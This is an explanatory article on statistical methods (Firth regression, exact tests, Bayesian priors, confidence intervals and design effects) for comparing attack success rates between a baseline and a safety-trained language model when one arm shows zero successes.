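The penalised likelihood ratio test uses the same fit but gives a different answer. With separate rates, the penalised log-likelihood peaks at −13.274, leaving out the constant. With b fixed at zero, the best shared rate is 5/42, or 11.9%, and the peak is −15.331. The test statistic is twice the difference between the peaks, 4.11, and the p-value is 0.043. The odds ratios that this test does not reject form an interval from 0.0007 to 0.93.

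The likelihood ratio and Wald tests disagree because the penalised log-likelihood is asymmetric around the estimate of b, −2.41. Raising b to 0 makes the 20 failures on the safety-trained model much less probable, and the likelihood ratio statistic for this change is 4.11. If b falls by the same amount, to −4.83, only the added half success lowers the log-likelihood, and the statistic is 1.44. The Wald test assumes a symmetric curve and gives 2.38 for both changes, so it understates the evidence against b = 0.

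The likelihood ratio version is the better choice. Its p-value of 0.043 is close to those from the score test (0.035) and the unconditional exact test with the same ranking (0.039). If both models had a true rate of 10%, a penalised statistic of 4.11 or more would occur in 3.4% of tests, so the p-value is slightly cautious. When both arms are large and equal in size, the test needs five baseline successes to reach the 5% level, one more than the score test.

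The interval's upper limit of 0.93 is more trustworthy than its lower limit of 0.0007. The 20 failures support the upper limit, but the lower limit exists only because of the half success. The ordinary likelihood never rules out an odds ratio for being too small, so the lower limit is not evidence that the reduction has a maximum.

Williams (2018), in *Analyzing Rare Events with Logistic Regression*, warns users of Stata's firthlogit command not to drop the predictor when they fit the restricted model, but to fix its coefficient at zero so that it still contributes to the penalty. In the invented example, dropping the predictor happens to give almost the same statistic, 4.13. But it would give 5.51 if the analyst had coded the safety-trained model as 2 instead of 1, a change that should make no difference. The manual for R's logistf package, *Firth's Bias-Reduced Logistic Regression* (2023),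 describes intervals based on the penalised profile likelihood, which avoid the Wald test's symmetry assumption.

### Always finite, sometimes wrong

Users of the method had long noticed that its estimates were always finite, but Kosmidis and Firth proved this only in 2020. They showed that, if no predictor is redundant, the determinant of the information matrix approaches zero whenever any coefficient goes to infinity, so its logarithm goes to minus infinity. The ordinary log-likelihood can never exceed zero, so it cannot offset this, and the penalised likelihood must peak at finite values. The result also holds with any other positive number in place of the ½ in the penalty.

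A second theorem describes how the penalty moves the fitted rates, as a group, towards 50%. The determinant is largest when all coefficients are zero, which makes the predicted rate 50% for every observation. In the example, both rates rise, from 20% to 21.4% and from 0% to 2.4%. The coefficients usually shrink too, but the theorem does not guarantee that each one will.

Kosmidis and Firth also point out a side effect that they think users have largely overlooked. A test with a fixed number of attempts has only a finite number of possible results, so the method can produce only a finite number of intervals. A large enough true effect lies outside all of them, whatever the confidence level. This applies to both Wald and penalised profile intervals.

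The problem can arise at plausible attack success rates. Suppose the true rate is 20% for the baseline and one in 100,000 for the safety-trained model, so the true odds ratio is about 0.00004. With 20 attempts per model, the 95% profile interval extends that low only if at least 17 attacks succeed against the baseline and none succeed against the safety-trained model. The chance of that is about one in a billion, so the interval's coverage is practically zero. The error understates the effect of safety training, which is less dangerous for a safety claim than overstating it.

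### Firth against exact logistic regression

Exact logistic regression is the main alternative that also works with zeros. It extends Fisher's test to give an estimate as well as a p-value. Given four successes in total, the probability that j of them were against the safety-trained model is proportional to C(20, j) · C(20, 4 − j) · θ^j, where θ is the odds ratio. As in Fisher's test, this probability does not depend on the baseline rate. With j = 0 the maximum-likelihood estimate of θ is again zero, so programs instead report a median-unbiased estimate, the value of θ at which j = 0 has a probability of one half. In the example this estimate is 0.165, with a 95% interval from 0 to 1.42. The interval includes 1, as Fisher's p-value of 0.106 implies.

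SAS's *Firth’s Penalized Likelihood Compared with Other Approaches* runs both methods on 1,000 simulated tables of 100 observations each. About 40 observations in each table have a success rate near one in three million, and the rest have a rate of 73%, so almost every table has an empty cell. The odds ratio here is the higher-rate arm over the lower:

| | Mean estimate | Smallest lower limit | Largest upper limit |
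|---|---|---|---|
| Firth | 232 | 10.4 | 111,317 |
| Exact | 152 | 11.2 | infinite |
| True value (e^16) | 8.9 million | | |

SAS concludes that Firth's method compares favourably. Both methods gave strong evidence of an effect in every table, but the estimates were too small by factors of roughly 38,000 and 58,000. The largest upper limit from Firth's method in 1,000 attempts was about an eightieth of the true value, so none of its nominal 95% intervals contained that value, as expected from Kosmidis and Firth's argument. The exact intervals all had an infinite upper limit, which is less informative but correct.

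An odds ratio of 8.9 million is an extreme test case, but a fair one for red teaming, since developers hope for a model that attacks almost never break. When no attacks succeed, both estimates depend mainly on the number of attempts and hardly at all on the true success rate.

### Is it better to collect more data?

A tester who sees no successful attacks might keep attacking until one succeeds, which removes the separation and lets ordinary logistic regression work. Šinkovec, Geroldinger and Heinze compared this strategy with applying Firth's method to the original data in *Bring More Data!* (2019). They simulated 72 scenarios, 1,000 times each, with 80, 200 or 500 observations, overall event rates of 10% or 25%, and between two and ten predictors. When a dataset showed separation, they added observations until the separation disappeared.

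When each method's mean squared error was multiplied by its sample size to account for the extra data, Firth's method on the original data did better than adding observations to remove separation in all but four scenarios, where the two were nearly equal. In the most extreme scenario, the sample needed to remove separation averaged 11.8 times the original size. The largest single increase was 6,424 observations.

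Sampling until the missing outcome appears also introduces bias. One example is a study of bowel preparation before colonoscopy. In the first 4,132 patients, the procedure succeeded for all 239 who took one of the preparations, and Firth's method put that preparation's coefficient at 1.95. The investigators continued to 5,000 patients, by which time the procedure had failed once in this group, and the estimate fell to 1.01. In the added patients alone it was −0.84, which would mean that the preparation was worse than the reference. Continued sampling tended to bias Firth's estimates towards zero. In ordinary logistic regression, this bias is partly offset because the method exaggerates effects in small samples. A red-team tester who stops at the first success on the safety-trained model would likewise make it look more vulnerable than it is.

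A larger test is still worth planning from the start, because Firth's method did badly in the smallest samples. With 80 observations and an event rate of 10%, its power stayed near 5% even for the strongest effects. That design put about 80% of the observations in one group, and power is higher when the two groups are equal in size. For example, if attacks succeed 20% of the time on the baseline model and never on the safety-trained model, the penalised likelihood ratio test has a 59% chance of reaching significance with 20 attempts per model.

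### When the estimate points the wrong way

Firth's method adds half a success and half a failure to each arm, which changes the estimated rate much more in a small arm than in a large one. For example, a developer might have 10,000 logged attempts on an old model, of which 10 succeeded, and test a new model 20 times without a success. The observed rates are 0.1% and 0%. After adding the half-counts, they are 0.105% and 2.4%, and the odds ratio is about 23. The method therefore estimates that the new model is far easier to break, although none of the 20 attempts on it succeeded.

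At the old model's rate, the new model would have had 0.02 successes on average in 20 attempts, so the added half success is 25 times what anyone should expect. With k successes in n₀ attempts on the baseline and none in n₁ on the other model, the estimate points the wrong way whenever

(n₀ + 1)/(n₁ + 1) > 2k + 1.

Here the left side is 476 and the right side is 21. The new model would need 476 attempts with no successful attack before its estimated odds ratio fell below 1. The reversal cannot happen if both models get the same number of attempts and at least one attack on the baseline succeeds.

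*Separation and Rare Events* (Beiser-McGrath, 2020) found this reversal in data on international relations. One dataset has 805 observations of pairs of states that both had nuclear weapons, with no wars among them, and 454,814 observations of other pairs, with 62 wars. After the half-counts are added, war looks about 4.5 times as likely between nuclear powers. (The paper gives a factor of six, which comes from rounded rates.) In another dataset, none of the 26 cases in which one state began sanctions against another coincided with war, while there were 32 wars in about 368,500 other cases. Firth's method gives a coefficient of 5.37 (interval 0.52 to 7.37), which is an odds ratio of more than 200. A researcher who relied on this result would report a statistically significant finding that sanctions lead to war.

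The red-team version is less alarming, since the penalised likelihood ratio test gives a p-value of 0.14. But the reversal probably contributes to the many false positives that Rainey found for Wald tests on Firth's estimates. One of his simulated scenarios had 1,000 observations, a rare outcome and five observations in the group of interest.

### Priors centred on no difference

The reversal happens because the Jeffreys prior for the coefficient b depends on the intercept. When the baseline rate is very low, the prior gives more weight to large positive values of b than to equally large negative ones. Beiser-McGrath recommends giving each coefficient its own prior, centred at zero. If the data favour a negative b and the prior is symmetric about zero, the peak of the posterior cannot be positive.

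A common choice is the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. With a scale of 2.5, it puts half its probability on coefficients between −2.5 and 2.5, or odds ratios between 0.08 and 12, but still allows much larger effects. Another choice is the log-F family, whose priors can be entered as invented data. The log-F(1,1) prior acts like one extra attempt that is half a success and half a failure, entered as a row with x = 1 and no intercept. Any program that accepts fractional counts and lets the user omit the intercept for a row can fit it. The log-F(2,2) prior acts like two such attempts.

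This table compares the estimates for the example and for the comparison with the old model. The Cauchy and log-F rows give the peak of the posterior with no prior on the intercept:

| Method | Odds ratio, 4 of 20 against 0 of 20 | Odds ratio, 10 of 10,000 against 0 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Firth | 0.089 | 23 |
| Exact, median-unbiased | 0.165 | 36 |
| Cauchy, scale 2.5 | 0.093 | 0.94 |
| log-F(1,1) | 0.096 | 0.93 |
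| log-F(2,2) | 0.18 | 0.96 |

In the first comparison, the Cauchy and log-F(1,1) priors nearly agree with Firth's method, because near the estimate each pulls on b about as strongly as 0.4 of a successful attack. In the second, they leave the odds ratio close to 1, which is appropriate because 20 failures give almost no information about a model when the alternative is a rate of 0.1%. The exact estimate also reverses, because the chance that no success falls on the new model is 98% at an odds ratio of 1 and drops to one half only at a much higher odds ratio. The exact interval still includes every value from 0 to well above 36, so the estimate is misleading only if someone quotes it without the interval.

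Beiser-McGrath notes that the protection fails if the regression has a separate coefficient for each arm and no intercept. Each prior then pulls the estimated rate for its arm towards 50%, and the smaller arm's estimate moves further, as it does under Firth's penalty.

### Adding attack types and other predictors

Red-team results usually record the type of attack, the language and the category of harm as well as the model. Each extra term in the regression makes separation more likely. Firth's method still gives finite estimates, but in total it adds half an artificial success and half an artificial failure for every coefficient. A regression with ten attack types and a term for the model has 11 coefficients, so the method adds 5.5 successes. In the example, attacks succeeded only four times, so most of the successes behind the estimates would be artificial.

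Exact logistic regression handles extra predictors by holding more totals fixed, such as the number of successes for each attack type. Suppose the 20 attempts on each model were ten direct requests and ten role-play prompts, and all four successes came from role-play. If the models are equally vulnerable, any four of the 20 role-play attempts are equally likely to be the successes, so the chance that all four fall on the baseline is C(10,4)/C(20,4), or 4.3%. Doubling this gives a p-value of 0.087. The direct requests don't affect the calculation because they produced no successes. If each attack type had produced two successes, the chance would be (45/190)², or 5.6%, and the p-value 0.112. The p-value without attack type as a predictor was 0.106.

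If every attempt has its own value of some predictor, such as prompt length, fixing the totals in exact logistic regression leaves few arrangements to compare, or only one. The method can also run out of memory, as it did with more than 200 observations, many predictors or continuous ones in simulations that Heinz Leitgöb presented in 2013 and Williams relays. That limit is partly due to the software of the time, but the shortage of arrangements would remain with any software. In the same simulations, penalised estimates seemed unbiased even with very few events.

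Ordinary logistic regression with too many coefficients can also inflate the odds ratio, even when no count is zero. In a second SAS simulation, each dataset had 20 matched pairs, and the regression had a separate term for each pair. The mean odds ratio was 112 with ordinary logistic regression, 4.2 with exact logistic regression and 4.9 with Firth's method. An analyst who gives every prompt its own coefficient risks the same inflation.

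Priors on individual coefficients are more flexible here. An analyst can put a log-F or Cauchy prior on the attack types, where zeros are mostly a nuisance, and decide separately what to assume about the difference between the models. But Šinkovec and colleagues point out that the results with such priors depend on how the analyst codes and scales the predictors. Recoding the predictors by a linear transformation doesn't change Firth's fitted rates.

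### Correcting the predicted rates

Firth's method reduces bias in the coefficients but introduces bias in the predicted rates. *Firth’s logistic regression with rare events* (Puhr, Heinze and colleagues, 2016) describes a bias towards 50% that grows as the outcome becomes rarer. In the example, the two fitted rates average 11.9%, while 10% of the attempts succeeded.

They propose two corrections. FLIC keeps Firth's coefficients but changes the intercept until the average predicted rate equals the observed one. FLAC goes back to the invented half-counts and adds a term to the regression that marks them as invented, so that they can no longer shift the overall rate. They still restrain the other coefficients. In the example the corrections give these results:

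| | Baseline | Safety-trained | Average | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 20% | 0% | 10% | 0 |
| Firth | 21.4% | 2.4% | 11.9% | 0.089 |
| FLIC | 18.1% | 1.9% | 10% | 0.089 |
| FLAC | 18.5% | 1.5% | 10% | 0.066 |

In simulations by Puhr and colleagues, both corrections also gave more accurate predictions than Firth's method for individual combinations of predictors. FLAC introduced some bias into the coefficients but reduced their mean squared error.

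The gain is doubtful for a plain comparison of two models. Both corrections fix the average by lowering the baseline's predicted rate below the observed 20% to offset a rate above zero for the other model. They are more useful in a regression with many predictors, used to predict success rates for particular kinds of attack. In either case, a predicted rate of 1.5% or 1.9% does not replace the upper bound on the safety-trained model's rate, which is still 13.9% after 20 failures.

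### Does the Jeffreys prior supply too much information?

Firth's method is popular partly because it applies the Jeffreys prior automatically, which seems to spare the analyst from choosing a prior. Rainey (2016) disputes this in *Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models*, arguing that the Jeffreys prior often supplies too much information and can produce smaller estimates and narrower intervals than even highly sceptical priors.

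The argument rests on a theorem proved in the *Technical Appendix* (2016) to the paper. Under separation, the likelihood flattens as the coefficient moves towards its infinite estimate, so for extreme values of the coefficient the posterior is proportional to the prior. In the example, moving b from −5 to −15 improves the fit by only about 3%. Over the same range, the prior density falls by a factor of about 150 for the Jeffreys prior, 7 for the Cauchy prior, and almost nine million for a normal prior with a standard deviation of 2.5. The prior therefore almost entirely determines whether an analyst concludes that safety training cut the odds by a factor of 150 or three million.

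To make these assumptions visible, Rainey proposes looking at the partial prior distribution. The analyst holds the other coefficients at their maximum likelihood estimates, considers only values in the direction of the separation, and translates them into quantities that people can judge. In the example, that means fixing the baseline's rate at 20% and asking which rates each prior expects for the safety-trained model before the test, given that it is harder to break:

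| Prior | Median rate | Chance of a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys | 5.3% | 7% |
| Normal, standard deviation 2.5 | 4.4% | 3% |
| log-F(1,1) | 4.1% | 8% |
| Cauchy, scale 2.5 | 2.0% | 27% |

The supposedly neutral Jeffreys prior implies the smallest benefit from safety training of the four priors, as measured by the median. A developer whose earlier safety training usually pushed attack success rates below 0.1% would have good reason to reject this prior.

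Boonstra, a biostatistician, instead cites this prior as an example of a nearly flat one, and holds that a good default should shrink poorly determined coefficients mildly and leave well-determined ones alone. The two descriptions are compatible because the prior's influence depends on the data. With hundreds of successes and failures in each arm, adding half a success barely changes the estimate, so the prior is nearly flat in effect, but when one arm has no successes, only that half keeps the estimate away from zero.

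Šinkovec and colleagues defend Firth's method on the grounds that it has a theoretical justification, since it removes the leading term of the bias, while the support for Cauchy and log-F priors comes mostly from how well they perform in practice. This is a strong argument for routine use in moderate samples. It is weaker when one arm has no successes, because the theory concerns large samples, and the half-count estimate for a model with a 1% attack success rate is badly biased after 20 attempts.

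The strength of the penalty is also open to choice. Kosmidis and Firth allow any positive multiplier a in place of ½, and they cite proposals to use about 0.1 when the aim is to predict rare events. For two arms, the multiplier is simply the number added to each of the four counts:

| Added to each count | Odds ratio in the example |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.020 |
| 0.5 (Firth) | 0.089 |
| 1 | 0.162 |

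Over this range the estimate grows almost in proportion to the amount added, so an odds ratio of 0.089 reflects the penalty as much as it reflects the models. The upper limit varies less, from 0.54 with no penalty to 0.93 with Firth's. An analyst who reports a penalised estimate should name the penalty, give the upper limit, and show the estimate under at least one other prior.

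## How large the reduction is: difference, ratio and odds ratio

An interval is easier to defend than a penalised estimate, but how informative it is depends on the measure. When 4 of 20 attacks succeed against the baseline and 0 of 20 against the safety-trained model, the attack success rate drops by 20 percentage points, and the ratio of the two rates and the odds ratio are both 0. Both limits of the interval for the drop are informative, but only the upper limit is informative for either ratio, because the estimate is already at the lowest possible value.

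### What each measure tells a decision-maker

The difference in success rates shows how many fewer attacks would succeed. If the models faced 1,000 more attacks like the ones tested, a drop of 20 percentage points would mean 200 fewer successes. The drop cannot exceed the baseline's success rate, so if attacks break the baseline only 2% of the time, the drop can be at most 2 points, however good the training is.

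The ratio gives the safety-trained model's rate as a fraction of the baseline's, which helps in comparing reductions across attack sets of different strength. But it depends on whether the analyst counts successes or failures. Fay and Hunsberger give the example of a trial of the antibiotic doxycycline against a parasitic worm, in which 67 of 69 treated patients and 10 of 63 untreated patients cleared the parasite. Treated patients were 6.1 times as likely to be cured, while untreated patients were 29 times as likely to stay infected. In the red-team example, the ratio of attack success rates is 0, but the ratio of attack failure rates is 100% to 80%, or 1.25, so the same 40 attempts could be reported as attacks no longer working or as the model resisting 25% more often.

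The difference and the odds ratio do not have this problem, because swapping the outcomes only reverses the sign of the difference and inverts the odds ratio. Logistic regression estimates the odds ratio, but people easily misread it as a ratio of rates. If training cuts the attack success rate from 50% to 10%, the ratio of rates is 0.2 and the odds ratio is 0.11, so a fivefold reduction can look like a ninefold one. For a cut from 2% to 0.4%, both are close to 0.2.

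### Newcombe's interval for the difference

The textbook interval for the drop runs from 2.5 to 37.5 percentage points, but it includes no uncertainty about the model with no successful attacks. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011), in *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions*, warn that this interval performs poorly unless the sample is large.

Robert Newcombe's method, published in 1998, replaces the standard errors with the Wilson limits for each model. These run from 8.1% to 41.6% for the baseline and from 0% to 16.1% for the safety-trained model. The drop would be smallest if the baseline's true rate were low and the safety-trained model's were high. The baseline's lower limit is 11.9 points below its observed rate, and the safety-trained model's upper limit is 16.1 points above its own. Adding these distances would assume that chance had misled the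 testers about both models at once, so Newcombe squares them, adds the squares and takes the root, as one does with independent standard errors:

√(11.9² + 16.1²) = 20.05.

Subtracting this from 20 gives a lower limit of −0.05 points. For the upper limit, the baseline's rate could be 21.6 points higher than observed, but the safety-trained model's rate cannot be lower than the observed zero, so the limit is 20 + 21.6 = 41.6 points. This equals the upper limit for the baseline's own rate, because the reduction cannot be larger than that rate.

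This construction is also called the square-and-add method. The statistics text *Confidence intervals* points out that it reproduces the textbook interval when the limits for each model are the textbook ones. In the example, those limits are 17.5 points from the baseline's observed rate and 0 points from the safety-trained model's, which again gives 2.5 to 37.5 points. The improvement therefore comes entirely from the better limits for each model.

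### The Miettinen–Nurminen interval and other choices

The Miettinen–Nurminen interval tests each candidate drop δ separately. For each one, the analyst finds the two rates exactly δ apart that fit the data best, and computes the standard error from those fitted rates instead of the observed ones. The interval keeps δ if the observed drop d satisfies

|d − δ| ≤ 1.96 · √([p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ + p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁] · N/(N − 1)),

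where p₀ and p₁ are the fitted rates and N is the total number of attempts. At a drop of 1.9 points, the fitted rates are 10.1% and 8.2% and the standard error is 9.2 points, so the observed drop of 20 is just within reach. The interval runs from 1.9 to 41.9 points.

The Miettinen–Nurminen interval excludes zero and Newcombe's does not, but their lower limits are only two points apart. The Miettinen–Nurminen interval is derived from a test. According to *Confidence Intervals for Independent Proportions in R*, a guide from PSI AIMS, a group of statisticians in the pharmaceutical industry, it always agrees with a version of the chi-squared test that multiplies the statistic by (N − 1)/N. Here the multiplication reduces the statistic from 4.44 to 4.33, with a p-value of 0.037. This interval is therefore a better choice than Newcombe's for an analyst who reports a score test, because the test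 and the interval can disagree about zero only through this small factor.

The table compares these intervals with three others and includes each method's upper limit on the ratio, where it has one:

| Method | Drop in attack success rate, in points | Upper limit on the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 2.5 to 37.5 | none |
| Agresti–Caffo | −1.4 to 37.7 | – |
| Newcombe | −0.05 to 41.6 | 1.004 |
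| Miettinen–Nurminen | 1.9 to 41.9 | 0.89 |
| Uniform prior on each rate | 0.2 to 38.6 | 0.98 |
| Melded exact | −3.3 to 43.7 | 1.37 |

The Agresti–Caffo method adds one success and one failure to each model's results and then applies the textbook formula. It is easy to do by hand, but it still relies on the normal approximation.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the uniform priors for comparing two language models on a small test. The analyst draws many pairs of rates from the two posteriors and takes the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. The same draws give a 97.6% probability that the safety-trained model in the example is the safer one. In their simulations, the textbook interval for the difference contained the true value far too rarely in small samples. The Bayesian interval did well, although they again drew the true rates from its own prior. Their printed code uses only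 2,000 draws. An analyst should use many more, because the lower limit in the example is so close to zero that about one run in three would put it on the other side of zero.

The melded interval, which Fay and Hunsberger review, is the most cautious. It treats each model's exact limits, taken across all confidence levels, as distributions. To compute the lower limit, it combines the less favourable distribution for each model. It agrees with Fisher's test on whether the rates differ, so it includes zero here, where Fisher's p-value is 0.106. Extensive calculations support the claim that its coverage is always at least 95%, but nobody has yet proved it.

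A Bayesian comparison shows how cautious Fisher's test is. Bowyer and colleagues cite Patricia Altham's 1969 result that the test corresponds to particular priors. In the example, these priors amount to one imaginary successful attack on the safety-trained model and one imaginary failed attack on the baseline. They give a 5.3% probability that the safety-trained model is easier to break, which is Fisher's one-sided p-value. Under uniform priors, the probability is 2.4%.

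Comparisons of these methods do not show one to be clearly best. *Statistical Methods in Recent HIV Noninferiority Trials* describes Newcombe's own study of eleven methods, mostly with 5 to 50 observations per group. His interval had better coverage than any of the simple methods, but he did not test any exact ones. Krishnamoorthy and Zhang (2015) found the Newcombe and Miettinen–Nurminen intervals comparable in coverage and precision. In *Confidence interval of risk difference by different statistical methods*, a reanalysis of antibiotic trials, both intervals had a median width of 13.6 percentage points, compared with 13.0 for the textbook interval. The new treatment was judged no worse than the old one in 165 of 216 cases with either method and in 170 with the textbook interval. The choice of interval matters little in such trials, where samples are large and zeros are rare, but the textbook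 interval should be avoided with 20 attempts and a zero.

Statsmodels, a widely used Python library, offers Newcombe's interval as its default for differences, although Bowyer and colleagues wrote that standard libraries lack it. For ratios, its default is an adjusted logarithmic method that adds half a success to each model's count and gives an upper limit of 1.93 in the example. The score option is better. The R package ratesci covers all three measures, as described in its manual, *Confidence Intervals and Tests for Comparisons of Binomial Proportions or Poisson Rates* (2026).

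### Upper limits on the ratio

The usual interval for a ratio is calculated from its logarithm, which has a standard error of √(1/x₁ − 1/n₁ + 1/x₀ − 1/n₀), where x₁ and x₀ are the numbers of successes. When x₁ = 0, the formula divides by zero. Möller and Ahrenfeldt (2021), in *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events*, argue that this is a defect of the formula and is unrelated to the strength of the evidence. They find it odd that a fall from 10% to 1% can count as strong evidence of an effect while a fall from 10% to 0% in a study of the same size does not.

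They applied a range of methods to invented trials in which 10% of the control group and none of the treated group had an event. These are some of the upper limits on the ratio, all from two-sided 95% intervals:

| Method | 2 of 20 against 0 of 20 | 10 of 100 against 0 of 100 | 20 of 200 against 0 of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one to every count | 2.96 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Turn one failure into a success | 5.08 | 0.77 | 0.37 |
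| Approximate odds ratio (Cornfield) | 1.89 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Exact odds ratio (Cornfield) | 5.28 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Mid-p odds ratio (Cornfield) | 3.43 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Uniform prior on each rate | 2.47 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Jeffreys prior on each rate | 2.07 | 0.26 | 0.12 |

The odds-ratio rows use the odds ratio as a stand-in for the ratio of rates, which is reasonable when both rates are low.

With 20 observations per group, the limits range from 1.9 to 5.3, so all of them are compatible with a treatment that does harm. With 200 per group, every limit is below 0.4. Möller and Ahrenfeldt conclude that the choice of method matters in small samples and that the results are quite robust in large ones.

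That is true of the absolute gap between the limits, but not of the reduction factor. With 200 per group, the guaranteed reduction still ranges from 2.7-fold under the least favourable limit to eightfold under the most favourable. Most of this gap comes from the two methods that add a fictitious successful attack to the data. Without them, the limits run from 0.12 to 0.19. The published uniform-prior entry in the last column, 0.17, looks too low. A direct calculation gives 0.19, so the entry probably contains simulation error.

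Counting one failed attack as a success shows what the analyst would have concluded if one more attack had worked. This is a useful sensitivity check, but it is too pessimistic as an estimate, and in the red-team example it raises the upper limit to 2.05.

Möller and Ahrenfeldt did not evaluate coverage, which they considered infeasible because zero is the lowest possible count. But coverage depends on results both with and without zeros, so someone could calculate it for most of these methods. Until someone does, their table shows how much the methods disagree but not which one is right.

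### When a vague prior produces a tiny ratio

One Bayesian method, binomial regression, gave very different answers. It places one prior on the control group's rate and another on the logarithm of the ratio. Möller and Ahrenfeldt gave the log ratio a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 10,000, the kind of wide prior that analysts choose to assume as little as possible. For 2 of 20 against 0 of 20, the upper limit on the ratio was 0.015. That limit implies at least a 68-fold reduction, but by every method in the table, the same data are compatible with no reduction.

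The prior causes this because its standard deviation is 100, which puts 89% of its weight among ratios below 1 on reductions of more than a millionfold. Rainey showed that the posterior follows the prior at such extremes when the data are separated. The problem persists in larger samples, with a limit of 0.0008 at 200 per group.

Möller and Ahrenfeldt therefore prefer priors on the two rates, from which the analyst derives the ratio. A rate has to lie between 0% and 100%, so a uniform prior on it cannot imply an unintended belief in millionfold reductions. They also reject priors that give some probability to a true rate of exactly zero, because the analyst would have to choose that probability and it would strongly affect the interval. This seems right for red teaming, because a developer who assumes a 30% chance that its model is unbreakable has assumed much of what the test is supposed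 to show.

### No successes on either model

If no attack succeeds against either model, the ratio and the odds ratio are both 0 divided by 0. Fay and Hunsberger explain that this result carries no information about either measure, because it is likely whenever both true rates are very low, whether their ratio is 100 or 1/100. With true rates of 1% and 0.01%, two sets of 20 attempts would both have no successes 82% of the time, whichever model had the higher rate. Fay and Hunsberger set the p-value to 1 for every hypothesis about the ratio.

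When neither model shows a successful attack, Bayesian software will still report an interval for the ratio, but that interval comes from the priors. With uniform priors, the 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 37 for 20 attempts per model and from about 0.03 to 39 for 2,000, so a hundred times as much data barely changes it.

The difference, by contrast, has an estimate of zero and a meaningful interval. Newcombe's method gives −16.1 to 16.1 points for 0 of 20 against 0 of 20, and −0.2 to 0.2 points for 0 of 2,000 against 0 of 2,000. With the larger test, a developer replacing an old model could claim that the new one is at most 0.2 points easier to break with these attacks. PSI AIMS's *Confidence Intervals for Independent Proportions in SAS* warns that the standard SAS procedure prints no interval in this situation, although analysts can and should report one.

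Categories with no successful attacks on either model also matter when testers combine results across categories. Jiang, Cao and Shan (2020), in *Accurate confidence intervals for risk difference in meta-analysis with rare events*, combined 18 schizophrenia trials that compared deaths under injected and oral drugs. Nobody died in either group in eight of the trials, which had 42% of all the patients. Jiang and colleagues kept these trials because their sample sizes still provide information about the overall difference. Suppose a red-team test had a second category, with 20 more attempts per model and no successes on either. The average drop across the two categories would be 10 percentage points, compared with 20 if the testers left out the empty category.

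### Why "100% reduction" needs an upper limit

A ratio of 0 is a 100% reduction, which accurately describes the attempts. But the reduction is 100% both for 1 of 20 against 0 of 20 and for 400 of 2,000 against 0 of 2,000, while the exact upper limit on the odds ratio is 39 in the first comparison and about 0.007 in the second.

For large equal arms and rare successes, there is a simple formula for this limit. If the true ratio is θ, each success falls on the baseline with probability 1/(1 + θ), so all k successes fall there with probability 1/(1 + θ)^k. Setting this equal to 2.5% gives

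θ = 0.025^(−1/k) − 1,

which is close to 3.7/k when k is large. The limit depends on the number of successful attacks on the baseline and hardly at all on the number of attempts. Möller and Ahrenfeldt's results show the same pattern. Their approximate odds-ratio limit was 0.35 for 10 of 100 against 0 of 100, and 0.38 for 10 of 10,000 against 0 of 10,000.

| Baseline successes, none on the other model | Upper limit on the ratio | Smallest reduction the result supports |
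|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.51 | none |
| 10 | 0.45 | 55% |
| 20 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 39 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 371 | 0.01 | 99% |

A claim of at least a tenfold reduction therefore requires 39 successful attacks on the baseline if both models face the same number of attempts. Fewer are needed if testers attack the safety-trained model more often. If that model faces r times as many attempts and they all fail, the limit is r times smaller, so ten baseline successes are enough when r is 5. With four baseline successes, as in the invented example, r would have to be at least 16.

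## Repeated samples, shared prompts and paired attacks

Testers who need more attempts often resend the same prompts. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so a prompt can fail 49 times and succeed on the 50th. Sending 20 prompts 50 times each gives 1,000 attempts. If they all fail, the single-arm bound puts the safety-trained model's true attack success rate below 0.3%.

That bound is too low because it assumes 1,000 independent attempts, but the test contains only 20 different attacks. A model that resists a prompt once will probably resist it again, so another failed attempt with the same prompt adds less evidence than a failed attempt with a new one.

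### The design effect

The size of this problem depends on ρ, the correlation between the results of two attempts with the same prompt. If prompt i has its own true success rate pᵢ, and p is the average over all prompts of that kind, then

ρ = Var(pᵢ) / (p(1 − p)).

ρ is 0 if every prompt has the same rate, and 1 if each prompt either always succeeds or always fails. If half the prompts succeed 40% of the time and the other half never do, the average is 20%, the variance is 0.04, and ρ is 0.04/0.16, or 0.25.

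For m attempts with one prompt, the variance of the number of successes has two parts. The attempts contribute m·p(1 − p) individually, and the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of attempts contribute ρ·p(1 − p) each. The total is

m·p(1 − p) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in brackets is the design effect, the ratio of the variance to what it would be if the attempts were independent. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives an effective sample size. With m = 50 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so 1,000 attempts count as about 64 independent ones.

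| ρ | Design effect | Effective attempts | 95% upper bound after no successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 169 | 1.8% |
| 0.3 | 15.7 | 64 | 4.6% |
| 0.5 | 25.5 | 39 | 7.4% |
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 13.9% |

Taking more samples per prompt soon stops helping. With 20 prompts, the effective sample size cannot exceed 20/ρ, which is 67 when ρ is 0.3, and ten samples per prompt already give an effective size of 54.

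A ρ near 0.3 is plausible for language models. Miller measured how much clustering increases the standard error on tests of Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the naive one. On MGSM, which asks each of 250 maths questions in ten languages, it was 1.88 times the naive one. Squaring 1.88 gives a design effect of 3.5, which implies a ρ of about 0.28. Repeats of an identical prompt could well be more alike than translations of a question.

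The design effect describes variance, so using it in a bound for zero successes is an approximation. The exact bound depends on how success rates vary between prompts. The 4.6% bound corresponds to a population in which about 14% of prompts succeed a third of the time and the rest never do. No other population with a ρ of 0.3 gives a higher bound. If the rates instead follow a beta distribution, a smooth curve commonly used for proportions, the bound is only 1.9%. The approximation is conservative if ρ is right.

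### An all-zero arm does not reveal its own ρ

Analysts normally estimate ρ by checking whether successes cluster on certain prompts. When there are no successes, the observed variance between prompts and s(1 − s), where s is the observed success rate, are both zero, so the estimate of ρ is 0/0, which is undefined.

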